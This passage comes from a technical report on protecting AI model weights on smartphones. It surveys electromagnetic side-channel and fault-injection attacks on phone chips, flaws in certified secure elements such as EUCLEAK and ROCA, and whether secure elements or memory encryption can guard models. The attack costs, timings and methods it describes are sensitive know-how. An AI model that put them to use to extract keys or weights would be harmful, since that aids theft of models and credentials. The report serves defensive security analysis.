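Android made a much bigger difference. The researchers wrote a simple app containing OpenSSL and let the operating system choose the core and its speed. Of 20 recordings, 11 came from the core type and speed they had prepared for. Most of those 11 contained bursts of interference, during which the results were no better than guesses. The two recordings the team analysed gave 416 and 387 correct bits.

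### Why the team could not recover the key from the app

With 416 bits correct, 105 are wrong or missing, far too many to find by trial and error. Even a recording free of interference would contain about 42 errors, because the researchers' classifier, the program that decides whether each bit is a 0 or a 1, was right 92 per cent of the time in tests on this target. If the attacker knew where those errors were, there would be 2^42 combinations to try, or about 4 trillion. Without their positions, the number rises to roughly 2^207. The classifier's confidence scores help to locate errors, but some wrong answers also score highly.

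An attacker can also combine partial information from many signatures made with the same key, but the mathematical methods for this require runs of consecutive bits with almost no errors. In the team's trials, a 20-bit run was useful only if the chance of any error in it was at most 1 per cent, so each bit had to be right about 99.95 per cent of the time. When the researchers kept only the roughly one-third of bits about which the classifier was most confident, 94.6 per cent were right. At that rate, about two in three 20-bit runs would contain an error.

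Oberhansl and colleagues conclude that no published method is suited to data as noisy as theirs. The app had no countermeasure against the attack, so the key's safety in this experiment depended on the noise and the lack of a suitable method. Cleaner measurements or a method that tolerates more noise could expose the key on the same phone.

### How the study's limits apply to an owner who wants the weights

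The experiment required a dismantled phone with its main chip exposed. The useful signals almost vanished when the metal shielding was in place, and disappeared outside the closed casing. The researchers used laboratory instruments, tested only one phone model, and trained the classifier on the phone they attacked. For convenience, they made the phone's software mark the start of each signature, although they expect that an attacker could do without this.

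These conditions make the attack impractical against people who keep their phones with them, as the study acknowledges. The conditions are less of an obstacle to an owner with a laboratory, who can dismantle the phone and train a classifier on it. The study recognises owners as possible attackers, since a signature meant to be legally binding loses its value if the signer can extract the key and blame someone else.

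A more serious limit is that Oberhansl and colleagues tested only one phone model. Some newer phones have faster chips with three types of core, and many have memory stacked on top of the processor, which makes close measurements harder. They expect the extra effort from varying speeds and cores to make no significant difference to the rating of an attacker with high attack potential, but did not test this. They also did not test the private cryptographic libraries inside TEEs, which may have better countermeasures than OpenSSL.

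The study is relevant to a model running on the same cores because it shows that data-dependent signals can leak from a modern phone processor even when Android is busy with other work. In one respect, weights would be easier to measure than a nonce because they stay the same from one token to the next. An owner could therefore run the model thousands of times and average out much of the noise.

But to copy Llama-3-8B at one byte per weight, an attacker would have to recover 64 billion bits, over 100 million times as many as in the nonce. Ordinary multiplication also has no step that spreads each secret bit across dozens of machine words. A model might still work with small errors that would make a key useless, but not with errors at the rate seen in the Android app. If 80 per cent of bits were right and the mistakes fell at random, only about one 8-bit weight in six would be intact. The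 study doesn't cover neural networks, graphics processors or NPUs, so it doesn't establish how practical such an attack would be.

The file's encryption key is a more realistic target for this kind of measurement because it is short and the main processor reuses it each time it loads the model. Under form B, a secure element that is too slow to decrypt gigabytes itself has to release this key to the main processor. File encryption normally uses a different algorithm, AES, so the ECDSA results do not carry over directly. Oberhansl and colleagues cite electromagnetic studies of AES on an iPhone 7 and a Raspberry Pi 4, so research on this question has at least begun.

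### How many phones have a secure element, and how many apps use it

Oberhansl and colleagues conclude that critical apps should have to use certified secure elements and that, in the long run, every smartphone needs one. They did not test a secure element, so their measurements cannot show how much better one would perform. They inferred their recommendation from the weakness of the alternative, a TEE on the same kind of processor that leaked in their tests.

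Their example is the EU's digital identity wallet, which has to keep its keys in certified, tamper-resistant hardware. For phones without a suitable chip, the plan is to keep them in a remote HSM. The phone then needs another key to prove its identity to the HSM, and that key is stored on the main processor. A model developer who keeps decryption keys on a server would have a similar problem, because the phone has to authenticate itself and then receive the key.

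The team also checked how many phones have a secure element that apps can use. Of twelve phones released after January 2022 in the Android Device Security Database, five supported StrongBox, and all twelve had a TEE. Google's Pixel phones and Samsung's Galaxy S series supported StrongBox, but mid-range models such as the Galaxy A55 did not.

A much larger sample than those twelve phones gives a lower figure. Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues (2026), in *DROIDCCT*, collected data from about 600 million Android devices between March and May 2024. They grouped the devices by memory and found StrongBox on 8.7 per cent of the premium group, 7.2 per cent of the middle group and 0.2 per cent of the cheapest. The proportion was rising, reaching 11.5 per cent among premium and mid-range devices from 2024.

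*KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that 45 per cent of Android devices and 96 per cent of iPhones had some form of secure element in 2023. The gap between 45 per cent and less than 9 per cent is probably due partly to what each study counted. A phone can contain a secure chip for payments without offering it to ordinary apps through StrongBox. The lower figure is more relevant to a developer who wants to protect a model key.

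Even when a phone has StrongBox, apps often leave it unused. Oberhansl and colleagues give several reasons:

- Android uses the TEE by default, so an app has to ask for StrongBox explicitly.
- Google advises developers to reserve StrongBox for apps that need the highest security.
- A separate chip is slower and can handle fewer operations at once. The messaging apps Signal, Telegram and Threema do not use it, because they have to encrypt a lot of data.
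- The chip may lack the algorithm that an app needs. On a Pixel 8, StrongBox supported only one elliptic curve for signatures.

Blessing and colleagues examined the code of nearly half a million apps. Among those whose developers reported collecting sensitive data, 5 per cent referred to StrongBox, and 56 per cent used neither StrongBox nor the TEE. Some developers had deliberately turned StrongBox off, including Salesforce, which did so in its Android software kit because it was "too slow". The researchers also found StrongBox slow. On a Pixel 8, encrypting one mebibyte (about a million bytes) took 15.43 seconds with StrongBox, 0.42 seconds with the TEE and 0.02 seconds in ordinary software.

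Google's advice has since become more discouraging. By February 2026, the Android documentation called StrongBox "not necessary" for most apps, according to the published version of *KeyDroid* (2026). Blessing and colleagues still consider it practical for small items, such as a key that encrypts other data. An AI company could therefore use StrongBox to protect the key to an encrypted model file. It would then have to either support only the small share of Android phones that have StrongBox or fall back on the TEE for the rest, in which case an owner could attack the weakest supported phone.

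### Taking control of a MediaTek chip

Fault injection threatens a model differently, because a single successful fault can give the attacker access to the whole phone, however large the secret is. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes an attack by the company's Donjon research team on MediaTek's Dimensity 7300, a chip used in many Android phones. It is made on a 4-nanometre process, at least a generation ahead of the one used for the Fairphone's chip.

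The team disturbed the chip as it ran its first start-up code and could then run their own code at the processor's highest privilege level, above both Android and the TEE. Ledger says no security barrier on the phone remained.

Each attempt took about a second and succeeded between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the time, so an attacker would need 100 to 1,000 attempts on average, or roughly 2 to 17 minutes. A low success rate gives little protection when a failed attempt only requires a restart.

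Developing the attack took longer. The Donjon began in February 2025 and gained control in early May. On ENISA's scale for smartcards, the time spent finding the attack would score 5 points, and the time needed to repeat it would score none if it was under an hour. The start-up code is part of the silicon, so a software update cannot change it on phones already sold.

MediaTek did not dispute the result. It replied that such attacks were outside the chip's scope because the chip was "designed for use in consumer products, not for applications such as finance" or hardware security modules. It said products with higher requirements, such as cryptocurrency wallets, should have suitable countermeasures. Ledger reports that MediaTek was responsive and informed the affected phone makers.

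MediaTek's reply is consistent with how the industry certifies TEEs, and a chip maker can reasonably decline to promise protection that its customers have not paid for. But the reply leaves AI developers with a problem, because phones with this chip are consumer products, and a valuable model on one would need the kind of protection that MediaTek associates with finance and HSMs.

Control at the highest privilege level would normally let an attacker read the memory of both the ordinary and the secure world, including any model weights there, though Ledger did not load a model or try to copy one. The attacker could copy the weights as a file, without having to infer them bit by bit as Oberhansl and colleagues did with a secret. The kind of TrustZone protection that Wang and colleagues use for language models would not prevent this.

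Adding a secure element would give only limited protection. It could still keep its keys secret, since the attack leaves the separate chip intact. But it cannot easily distinguish legitimate software from an attacker who controls the main processor. Blessing and colleagues describe this as a basic limitation of key-storage hardware, because an attacker who takes over the operating system can use a key without extracting it. With a wrapped model, the attacker could use the secure element to unlock the file key, as the phone's own software does, and then read the decrypted weights from memory.

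Ledger has a commercial interest, because it sells cryptocurrency wallets built around secure elements and argues in the same article that security should depend on such chips. Torpey (2026), in *Ledger Announces New Phone-Like Crypto Wallet at the Worst Possible Time*, reports that in October 2026 Ledger announced an $849 device that runs Android apps and has a separate secure element. MediaTek's response makes the attack credible, but the experiment didn't test a secure element, so Ledger's case for using them needs separate evidence.

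An attacker can also avoid the secure element, as happened with some of Ledger's own wallets. Torpey describes hidden implants in them that read the owner's recovery phrase from the screen during set-up and transmitted it. The secure element could not protect the phrase once the wallet displayed it. A model's weights are exposed in much the same way once the phone decrypts them.

### The firmware flaw of March 2026

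In March 2026 the Donjon published a second attack on MediaTek phones, which exploited an error in the start-up software and needed no fault injection. According to The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds* (2026), someone with physical access to a phone could extract the PIN and the keys that encrypt its storage in about 45 seconds. The team recovered secrets from several wallet apps, among them Trust Wallet and Phantom. The team estimated that the flaw could affect a quarter of Android phones, including models that use the TEE from Trustonic, Hayton's employer.

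MediaTek's *March 2026 Product Security Bulletin* (2026) gives a more restrained account, rating the flaw as medium in severity and describing it as a logic error that could reveal identifiers unique to a device. The bulletin lists 35 affected chips, including the Dimensity 7300. MediaTek had informed phone makers at least two months earlier and knew of no attacks in the wild. The medium rating may partly reflect the need for physical access, which the standard scoring system treats as an obstacle, but an owner who wants the weights already has that access.

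Such an owner already knows the PIN, but the storage keys could still be useful. Android normally hides an app's private files even from the phone's owner, and a developer may rely on this to conceal a model. After decrypting the storage, the owner could copy a model file that had no encryption of its own, without running the model. If the developer had encrypted the model separately, the owner would also need that key to read it.

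An update can fix this flaw, but not the weakness in the silicon. Installing the update protects people whose phones are stolen, but an owner who wants the weights can leave it uninstalled or buy an older phone. A developer could refuse to send models to phones that cannot prove they have the update, but this would not protect models already on those phones. If the proof comes from the TEE, an attacker with the control that the Donjon gained in its first attack might also be able to forge it.

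## Flaws found in chips that had been certified

Ledger and Oberhansl et al. both recommend secure elements but tested only ordinary phone processors. Other researchers have attacked security chips that had passed certification, and several recovered keys. These attacks matter for form B, in which a secure element protects the key to an encrypted model.

### A timing flaw in Infineon's software

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a flaw in the cryptographic library of Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure elements. Roche works for NinjaLab, a French company that tests such chips. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. Most of these were at grade AVA_VAN.5. The rest were at the next grade down and covered trusted platform modules (TPMs), security chips for computers.

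Like the experiment on the Fairphone, EUCLEAK targets the nonce *k* behind an ECDSA signature, because anyone who has the signature and its nonce can compute the private key. Infineon's software computed the inverse of the nonce, *k*⁻¹, with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides one number by another, then divides the divisor by the remainder, and so on. The time these divisions took depended on the numbers, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the timing.

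As a countermeasure, Infineon's software first multiplied the nonce by a random number, called a mask, so the algorithm never worked on the nonce itself. But the mask was only 32 bits long, so a computer could try all of its roughly 4 billion possible values. Someone who worked out the masked nonce from the timing could therefore find the real one. Infineon fixed the flaw by making the mask as long as the nonce.

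### Which products were affected and what the attack needed

Roche recovered keys from an older Feitian smartcard and from the YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to online accounts. Yubico acknowledged that the flaw affected every YubiKey 5 with firmware older than version 5.7. On two newer Infineon products, a TPM and a chip for connected devices, Roche saw signs of the same calculation but did not extract a key. Roche suspects that every Infineon security chip running the company's library was vulnerable. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this.

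The same chip can be safe with different software. Germany's BSI told the news site heise online (*Yubikey cloning attack*) that the country's identity cards and passports were not vulnerable, because they do not combine Infineon's chips with Infineon's library. Several large smartcard makers also write their own libraries.

An attacker had to open the device and measure the chip for a few minutes while it made signatures. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey, Roche used a more expensive oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, but considered the cheaper one good enough. Analysis of the measurements took about a day and revealed one private key. Because a YubiKey creates a separate key for each online account, the attacker had to repeat the measurements for every account.

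Finding the attack took far longer than carrying it out. Roche worked on it on and off for two years and had given up by the summer of 2023, after a first version failed. The Feitian card was essential because Roche could load known keys onto it and study how the software handled them, which a YubiKey does not allow.

*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes an attempt by the security company NCC Group to repeat the work in two weeks. The team built its own sensor and captured signals from the vulnerable calculation, but ran out of time before recovering a key. Kondziela calls this a successful replication. The attempt confirms that specialists can capture the signal quickly once they know from published work what to look for, but it does not independently confirm that they can recover a key.

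### The new certificates

Roche warned Infineon, its affected customers and the German and French certification bodies in April 2024. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and began shipping the new version in May. Infineon had a working patch by July. Neither step helped existing YubiKey owners, because the keys' firmware cannot be updated. Roche expects most other affected devices to remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

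BSI then issued new certificates for three Infineon TPM products with corrected software and was still reviewing other products at the time, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. In a conference talk also called *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2025) listed corrected library versions for every Infineon chip family except the oldest.

Later certificates are harder to interpret because some cover both affected and corrected versions of the library. In June 2025, BSI (2025) recertified an Infineon chip with three alternative versions, two of which Roche lists as affected and the third as corrected. A month later, BSI (2025) recertified a newer chip with one affected and one corrected version. A buyer who checks only the chip's name and grade cannot tell which version a product contains.

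BSI may have had good reason to keep the older versions. Both reports state that no attack with high potential succeeded, provided product makers apply all the measures the developer requires. In the June report, the manuals for the two older versions date from August 2024, four months after Roche's warning, so they may explain how to avoid the flaw. *Lessons learned from blackbox analyses of software and hardware cryptographic implementations* (Švenda, 2025) raises another possibility, that EUCLEAK ended up outside the scope of certification. In either case, a finished product's security would depend on how its maker used the certified chip.

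### Four earlier cases

This table lists four flaws of this kind that came before EUCLEAK. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, where Švenda works, discovered two of them.

| Case | Certificate held | Flaw | How researchers found it | Time undetected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUCLEAK (2024), Infineon chips | Common Criteria, mostly with AVA_VAN.5 | Timing of one step in signing depended on the nonce | Electromagnetic measurements | About 14 years | Corrected library and new certificates |
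| NXP chip in Google's Titan security key (2021) | EAL5+ for a closely related NXP card | Emissions revealed parts of the nonce | Electromagnetic measurements | At least 5 years | Newer chip families |
| TPM-Fail (2019), TPMs from Intel and STMicroelectronics | EAL4+ for the STMicroelectronics chip | Signing time depended on the nonce | Timing tests | Unclear | Firmware updates |
| Minerva (2019), Athena IDProtect smartcard | EAL4+ | Signing time revealed the length of the nonce | Timing tests on many products | About 7 years | A protected version of the same function |
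| ROCA (2017), Infineon smartcards and TPMs | EAL5+ | Generated keys had a hidden pattern | Statistical analysis of keys | At least 5 years | Firmware updates and new keys |

NinjaLab also carried out the attack on the Titan key. As with EUCLEAK, the researchers first studied a similar smartcard they could control. The attack needed about €12,000 of equipment and about six hours of measurements on the Titan key, according to a talk by Roche (2025). In *EUCLEAK*, another version of the talk, Roche notes that NXP's chip family was already old and had last received a certificate in 2015.

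ROCA was more serious in one respect, because an attacker needed only the public key, not the device. Švenda's group had collected more than 60 million newly generated key pairs for RSA, another common method of encryption and signing, from 22 software libraries and 16 types of smartcard. Keys from Infineon's chips had a recognisable structure, which reduced the time needed to break a 2,048-bit key from more than 6 quadrillion processor-years to about 140. Švenda estimates that 1 to 2 billion chips were affected.

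Minerva let an attacker recover the card's private key within half an hour by timing a few thousand signatures, again without electromagnetic measurements. The card's software used a fast arithmetic function that lacked protection against side channels. TPM-Fail was a similar timing flaw.

### Why evaluations miss flaws

Laboratories have less time to look for flaws than the researchers who later find them. Švenda doubts that a laboratory can usually think of creative attacks during a four-week evaluation, whereas academics can return to a problem for years. Švenda also says that laboratories have a conflict of interest, because one that is too tough on a developer may lose a customer.

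The roughly 80 evaluations that missed the flaw were not all fresh examinations, so lack of time may still help explain why it survived. Roche's count covers only 19 chip models, most of them with several successive certificates. When a developer applies for recertification, the laboratory can reuse earlier results and concentrate on what has changed. In the June 2025 case, BSI reports that the laboratory reused results from the previous year and focused on one added function and a revised manual. If the first evaluators of a library accept a weak countermeasure, later evaluators may have little reason to examine it again. However, BSI has guidance on how the age of a test affects its validity, so laboratories cannot reuse results indefinitely.

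Secrecy explains why outsiders did not find these flaws sooner. Developers keep their code and chip layouts confidential, partly because the scoring system rates a chip higher when attackers lack information about it. Švenda says independent researchers can usually obtain only cards that are one or two generations old. Secrecy slows attackers down, but it also hides errors from people who would report them. Secrecy doesn't explain why the laboratories missed EUCLEAK, because they can see the source code.

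By contrast, Švenda's group tested more than 25 cryptocurrency wallets and found none of the biased keys or timing leaks it was looking for. Some of the wallets had undergone private audits but had no Common Criteria or FIPS 140 certificate. Švenda attributes the result to the wallets' narrow range of functions, their safer default methods and the good open-source code that their makers can copy. However, several open-source libraries had flaws similar to Minerva.

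Certificates expire because researchers keep learning about attacks after a laboratory has finished its work. BSI recommends annual reassessment where other products depend on the result, and reserves the right to revoke a certificate if an exploitable flaw becomes known. To Roche's knowledge, EUCLEAK was the first side-channel attack on this form of the Euclidean algorithm, which other researchers had considered safe, so an evaluator working from published attacks would have had none to try on it.

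That is only a partial excuse. Infineon's mask suggests that its engineers knew the calculation needed protection, and researchers have known since 1996 that variable timing can expose keys. Roche was surprised to see variable timing in such a sensitive operation. Švenda attributes TPM-Fail and Minerva to a simpler cause, insufficient testing.

Certification can delay improvements. Changing a certified product requires further certification work, which costs money, so developers tend to make changes only when they have to fix an obvious flaw. Švenda lists this among the common causes of the vulnerabilities.

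### How much protection certified chips still give

EUCLEAK also contains evidence that certified chips are hard to attack. Before studying the inverse of the nonce, Roche looked for a weakness in the main part of the signature calculation and found none. Oberhansl and colleagues recovered most of the nonce from that same part on a phone's main processor. The two experiments used different chips, software and methods, so the comparison is only suggestive, but we would expect this difference if the countermeasures and testing worked. Kondziela calls Infineon's secure element "one of the hardest targets out there".

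The attack is also difficult to use against someone else. A thief would need the victim's YubiKey and often the password too, and would have to return the device in a repaired case before the victim noticed. NinjaLab therefore advises people to keep using affected YubiKeys, because going without one would leave them more exposed to phishing. That advice makes sense for login keys, but an owner attacking their own phone to extract a model faces none of these obstacles.

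Defenders of certification can also point out that known breaks are rare compared with the billions of chips in use. Švenda's list of publicly reported vulnerabilities in smartcards, TPMs and similar products has 26 entries from 1996 to 2025, and not all of these products were certified. Eleven involve fault injection or measurements of power use or electromagnetic signals, which normally require physical access to the device and specialist skills. Many of the others are errors in software or key generation, which may be easier to exploit.

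Comparing the list with the number of chips is misleading, though, because chips that share software also share its flaws. ROCA is one entry on the list but affected more than a billion chips. A developer choosing a secure element would benefit more from knowing how many certified designs contain an exploitable flaw.

### What the number of published breaks can show

The list cannot provide that figure. Academics working alone found 16 of the 26 vulnerabilities, while evaluation laboratories share the credit for two. This is probably because academics want publications and independent companies want publicity, while laboratories and developers usually keep their findings confidential. When certification works as intended, and a laboratory finds a flaw that the developer fixes before the chip goes on sale, the public never hears of it.

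Other flaws are missing because nobody has found them. Outside researchers usually work without the design documents, study products they can buy and look for results they can publish. A chip with no known flaws may have resisted many attacks, or few people may have tried to attack it. Known flaws can also be left out. Minerva is not on Švenda's list, although the same talk describes it at length.

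It is also unclear what to count as a failure. EUCLEAK could be counted as one flawed library, 19 chip models or about 80 evaluations that missed the problem. Dividing any of these by the number of certificates would give a precise-looking rate with little meaning.

The published cases show at least that exploitable flaws can survive the highest grade of vulnerability analysis, remain in deployed chips for more than a decade and affect a manufacturer's whole range. A developer who relies on a certified chip should therefore plan for the possibility that someone will eventually extract its keys.

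### Why it matters that keys can be replaced

For most uses of a secure element, such a plan is feasible. In all five cases, each successful attack exposed only one device's keys. Even with ROCA, where the attacker needed no access to the device, breaking each 2,048-bit key took about 140 processor-years. The owner of a cloned YubiKey can remove it from an online account and register a new one, after which the copied key is useless.

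EUCLEAK would not directly reveal the key to an encrypted model file, because the flaw was in signature software. However, a developer who sends model keys from a server may rely on such signatures to identify the phone. After a break, replacing the key that protected the model would not undo the damage, because the attacker would already have the weights.

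## Calculating whether a model fits in a secure chip and can be read fast enough

A developer can replace a stolen key but not stolen weights, so the safest place for the weights would be inside the certified chip, as in form A. This is possible only if the weights fit in the chip and the chip can read them fast enough.

### How much data a phone model has to read

Suppose a model has 3 billion weights, each stored in 4 bits (half a byte). The weights take up 3 billion × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 GB. If the model is dense, the hardware has to read nearly all of them to generate each token. At 20 tokens a second (about 15 English words), it has to read 20 × 1.5 GB = 30 GB every second.

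These assumptions are close to current practice. According to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola can run models of up to about 4 billion weights at 4 bits each. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) lists its on-device model at 16 bits per weight before optimisation and 2 bits afterwards, with scores about three points lower on each of two quality tests. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, a news article, says that one layer kept 4 bits, and the survey also rejects reports that the model uses 2 bits throughout.

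With every weight stored at 2 bits, the example model would take up 0.75 GB and need to be read at 15 GB a second. That saving is useful on a phone but makes little difference to the comparison with a secure element.

### What a secure element can hold

STMicroelectronics' *NFC controller and secure element system-on-chip* (2026) describes the ST54M, a certified chip for phones and watches that combines a secure element with the radio controller for contactless payments. The secure element has 4.5 MB of flash memory, so the example model would fill more than 330 chips. Each package measures about 3.6 by 3.8 millimetres, so laid side by side they would cover about 46 square centimetres, nearly half the face of a typical phone. The model would also leave no room for the operating system and payment software that the chip normally holds.

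Working memory is even scarcer. As a language model generates text, the hardware stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. In a model with 28 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, the cache grows by about 115 KB per token. The ST54M's 150 KB of working memory would run out at the second token.

STMicroelectronics' data sheets list a similar 3.3 MB of flash for the ST54L, another phone chip, but only 16 KB for the STSAFE-A120, a small secure element for authentication certified at AVA_VAN.5.

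| Chip | Permanent memory | Chips needed for 1.5 GB | Fastest interface compared | Time to move 1.5 GB through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST54M | 4.5 MB | 334 | 26 Mbit/s | 7.7 minutes |
| ST54L | 3.3 MB | 455 | 26 Mbit/s | 7.7 minutes |
| STSAFE-A120 | 16 KB | about 94,000 | 0.4 Mbit/s | 8.3 hours |

The interface speeds are upper limits, calculated as if the connection carried one bit of the model in every clock cycle and spent no time on commands or error checks.

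### What happens if the weights pass through the chip in pieces

A designer could get around the shortage of space by leaving the encrypted weights in the phone's ordinary flash storage. The secure element would fetch a piece, decrypt it, do its multiplications, erase it and fetch the next. Decrypted weights would still exist only inside the chip, but the whole model would have to pass through the chip's interface for every token.

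At an assumed 10 Mbit/s, moving the model's 12 billion bits takes 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. At the ST54M's maximum of 26 Mbit/s, it takes just under 8 minutes. Because the whole model must be read for each token, a 100-token answer would take about 13 hours at that maximum speed. Reaching 20 tokens a second would need an interface more than 9,000 times as fast.

A faster interface would not be enough, because the processor is also too slow. The ST54M uses a small 32-bit processor of the kind found in smartcards, and the model needs about 3 billion multiplications per token. Assuming the chip can do 100 million a second, each token would take 30 seconds even if reading the weights took no time. Software can sometimes check several draft tokens in one pass over the weights, but this speeds up generation only by a small factor, and a speedup in the thousands is needed.

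Makers of secure chips have a standard way to add storage. The *Security IC Platform Augmentation Package* from Eurosmart, the industry's European association, covers chips that use external permanent memory, either inside or outside the part that the laboratory evaluates. Some memory chips also have their own security functions. The *W75F32W 32M-bit Secure Serial Flash Memory Security Target* (2017) covers one that holds 32 megabits (4 MB), about as much as the ST54M. Larger ones may have appeared since, but they would not change the secure chip's interface or processor.

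Today's secure elements therefore fall far short of what Form A requires. A chip that could store gigabytes and read 30 GB a second is physically possible, but it would be an AI accelerator with a secure element's defences, and a laboratory would have to evaluate the whole chip.

### Apple's on-device models

Apple announced two on-device models in 2026. AFM 3 Core is a dense model with 3 billion weights, the size assumed above, while AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the task. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) lists the larger model for Macs and for the iPhone Air and iPhone 17 Pro models, and MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* gives the phones' working memory as 12 GB. Apple does not state the number of bits per weight. At 4 bits, the full model would take up 10 GB of the phones'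 memory, leaving only 2 GB for the operating system and all apps.

Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash storage and loads parts of it. Other companies also build models that use only some of their weights at a time, usually with a design called mixture of experts. Small routing layers select a few of the model's many groups of weights, called experts, for each token. The selection can change at every token, so all the experts normally have to be in working memory.

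Flash storage is too slow to load new experts for every token. It supplied about 2 GB a second on the test board that Wang and colleagues used for their TrustZone prototype. At that speed, a phone that fetched a new set of 4 billion weights for every token could generate about one token a second. Apple's model instead selects its experts when it first processes the prompt and updates the selection only periodically. A large proportion of the weights stay active all the time, so the phone has to swap only the rest.

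The table uses 4 bits per weight throughout.

| | 3 billion, dense | 20 billion, 1 billion active | 20 billion, 4 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for the whole model | 1.5 GB | 10 GB | 10 GB |
| Weights read per token | 1.5 GB | 0.5 GB | 2 GB |
| Reading speed for 20 tokens a second | 30 GB/s | 10 GB/s | 40 GB/s |
| ST54M chips needed to store it | 334 | 2,223 | 2,223 |
| One token's weights at 26 Mbit/s | 7.7 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 10.3 minutes |

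For form A, this design makes the shortage of storage almost seven times worse and improves the reading time only for the lightest tasks. In designs that decrypt weights outside the secure element, the phone has to decrypt new experts whenever it loads them, and only part of the model is readable in memory at any moment. An owner could probably still collect the rest by giving the model varied prompts until the phone had loaded every expert.

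Dense models for phones may grow as well. MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* relays a report that the startup PrismML shrank Alibaba's 27-billion-weight Qwen 3.6 to run entirely on an iPhone 17 Pro with all its weights active. At 4 bits each, the weights would need 13.5 GB, more than the phone's working memory, so PrismML must use fewer bits per weight. Even at 1 bit each, they would fill 750 ST54M chips. Qwen is an open model and needs no protection, but a company could compress a private model the same way.

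### Where form B makes the weights readable

Form B asks much less of the secure element, which only has to guard the key to an encrypted model file. iPhones already handle ordinary files in a similar way. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* and Apple's description of its file encryption set out the steps:

1. The phone opens a file and finds the file's own key in its metadata, in wrapped (encrypted) form.
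2. The Secure Enclave unwraps this key, using another key that protects a whole class of files.
3. The Enclave wraps the file key again with a temporary key that it shares with the AES Engine, a decryption circuit on the path between flash storage and working memory. It returns the result to the main processor.
4. The main processor passes the wrapped key to the AES Engine, which unwraps it without showing it to any software.
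5. The AES Engine decrypts the file as it arrives from flash, and the readable contents go into working memory.

This is about as secure as form B can be, because the file key never reaches the main processor. Someone who took over the operating system could not copy the key and decrypt the file on another computer. But if the file contained a model, they could copy the weights without the key, because the last step puts them into working memory in readable form.

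A phone with a separate secure element may have no such private link to a decryption circuit. The practical option is then for the secure element to release the file key to the main chip, which can decrypt gigabytes in about a second. Decrypting the model inside the secure element and sending the result back would take nearly 8 minutes on the ST54M, even if data flowed in both directions at full speed. At the rate that Blessing and colleagues measured for StrongBox encryption on a Pixel 8, it would take about six hours.

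The certificate stops applying as soon as the key leaves the chip:

| Stage | What an attacker could read there | Does the secure element's certificate apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The secure element stores the wrapping key | Nothing, unless the attacker breaks the chip | Yes |
| The secure element unwraps the file key | Nothing, unless the attacker breaks the chip | Yes for the hardware; the software that approves the request may need its own evaluation |
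| The main chip receives the file key | The key to the whole model file | No |
| The main chip decrypts the file | The key and the weights | No |
| Working memory holds the weights | The weights | No |
| The NPU fetches and multiplies the weights | The weights in transit, and signals that depend on them | No |

Apple's arrangement puts the file key out of software's reach in the third and fourth stages but doesn't change the final two, which last longest. The key crosses from one chip to another only once, when the phone loads the model. At 20 tokens a second, a dense model's full set of weights crosses the connection between the memory chips and the SoC 20 times a second while the model generates text.

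A secure element could also unwrap the key only for phones with unaltered software, but that would not stop an owner who measures the memory.

### Encrypting the working memory

Form C keeps the weights encrypted until they reach the processor that multiplies them. *ARADI and LLAMA*, by Greene, Motley and Weeks of the US NSA, proposes a fast cipher for this job. They explain that designers can often place a processor inside a secure enclave but cannot feasibly protect its working memory the same way. The processor should therefore encrypt what it writes to memory with a key that stays inside the protected boundary.

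Speed matters because the processor may have to wait for every read. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) compares two encryption methods. With direct encryption, the encryption engine puts each block of data through the cipher, so it can't start decrypting a block until it arrives. With counter mode, the engine encrypts a counter to produce random-looking bits, then combines them with the data in one very fast operation. It can prepare these bits while the data are still on their way if it already has the right counter.

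Fetching the counters also takes time, and newer server processors have dropped them. Wang, Kotra and colleagues (2024) report in *Counter-light Memory Encryption* that dropping them made memory encryption faster overall but left a significant delay, because decryption again has to wait for the data.

Model weights are an easier case than most data because they stay the same while the model runs and, in a dense model, the hardware reads them in the same order for every token. An engine could therefore decrypt the next layer while the accelerator works on the current one. Wang and colleagues' phone prototype uses this predictable order to load weights in advance. The delay in decrypting a single block should matter less than how much the engine can decrypt per second.

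Ordinary circuits can decrypt the 30 GB a second that the example model needs. The AES cipher works on blocks of 16 bytes, so 30 GB a second is nearly 1.9 billion blocks a second. A circuit that finished one block per clock cycle at 1 gigahertz would decrypt 16 GB a second, so two would be enough.

Apple already ships a small version of form C. The Secure Enclave uses part of the phone's ordinary memory, and a circuit called the Memory Protection Engine encrypts everything the Enclave writes there. The circuit also attaches a tag that reveals tampering and, since the A11 chip, detects attempts to replace data with an older copy. From the A14 onwards, the phone's NPU has a secure mode in which it processes face scans for the Enclave. A hardware controller switches the NPU between ordinary and secure tasks and clears the NPU's state each time. The secure tasks have their own memory range and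 encryption key.

Apple states that the Enclave's memory encryption involves no trade-off in performance or software complexity. But face recognition needs far less data than a language model, and Apple doesn't describe running its language models in the secure mode. The mode protects the owner's biometric data, which the owner has no reason to steal. Still, it shows that a consumer NPU can switch between ordinary work and work on encrypted memory.

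### Hardening the decryption engine

An ordinary encryption engine protects against someone who reads the memory chips or taps the wires to them, but a side-channel attack may still reveal its key. An engine decrypting a language model's weights would use that key nearly 2 billion times a second, giving an attacker plenty of measurements to average.

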